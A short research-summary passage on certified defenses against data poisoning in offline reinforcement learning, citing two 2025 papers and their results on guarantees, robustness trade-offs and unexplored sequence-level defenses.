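Other researchers protect the training of a policy. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise during training and proves a lower bound on the policy's expected return when an attacker has altered a limited amount of data. For the same bound, the method tolerated about ten times as many altered steps as altered episodes. But each episode had about 1,000 steps, so the episode-level guarantee covers far more altered steps when they are concentrated in a few episodes. The noise reduced the average return of a simulated running robot from 96.5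 to between 83.4 and 90.5. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that defenses against attacks on whole sequences remain largely unexplored, partly because existing defenses for online learning rely on interacting with the environment, which is impossible with only stored data.
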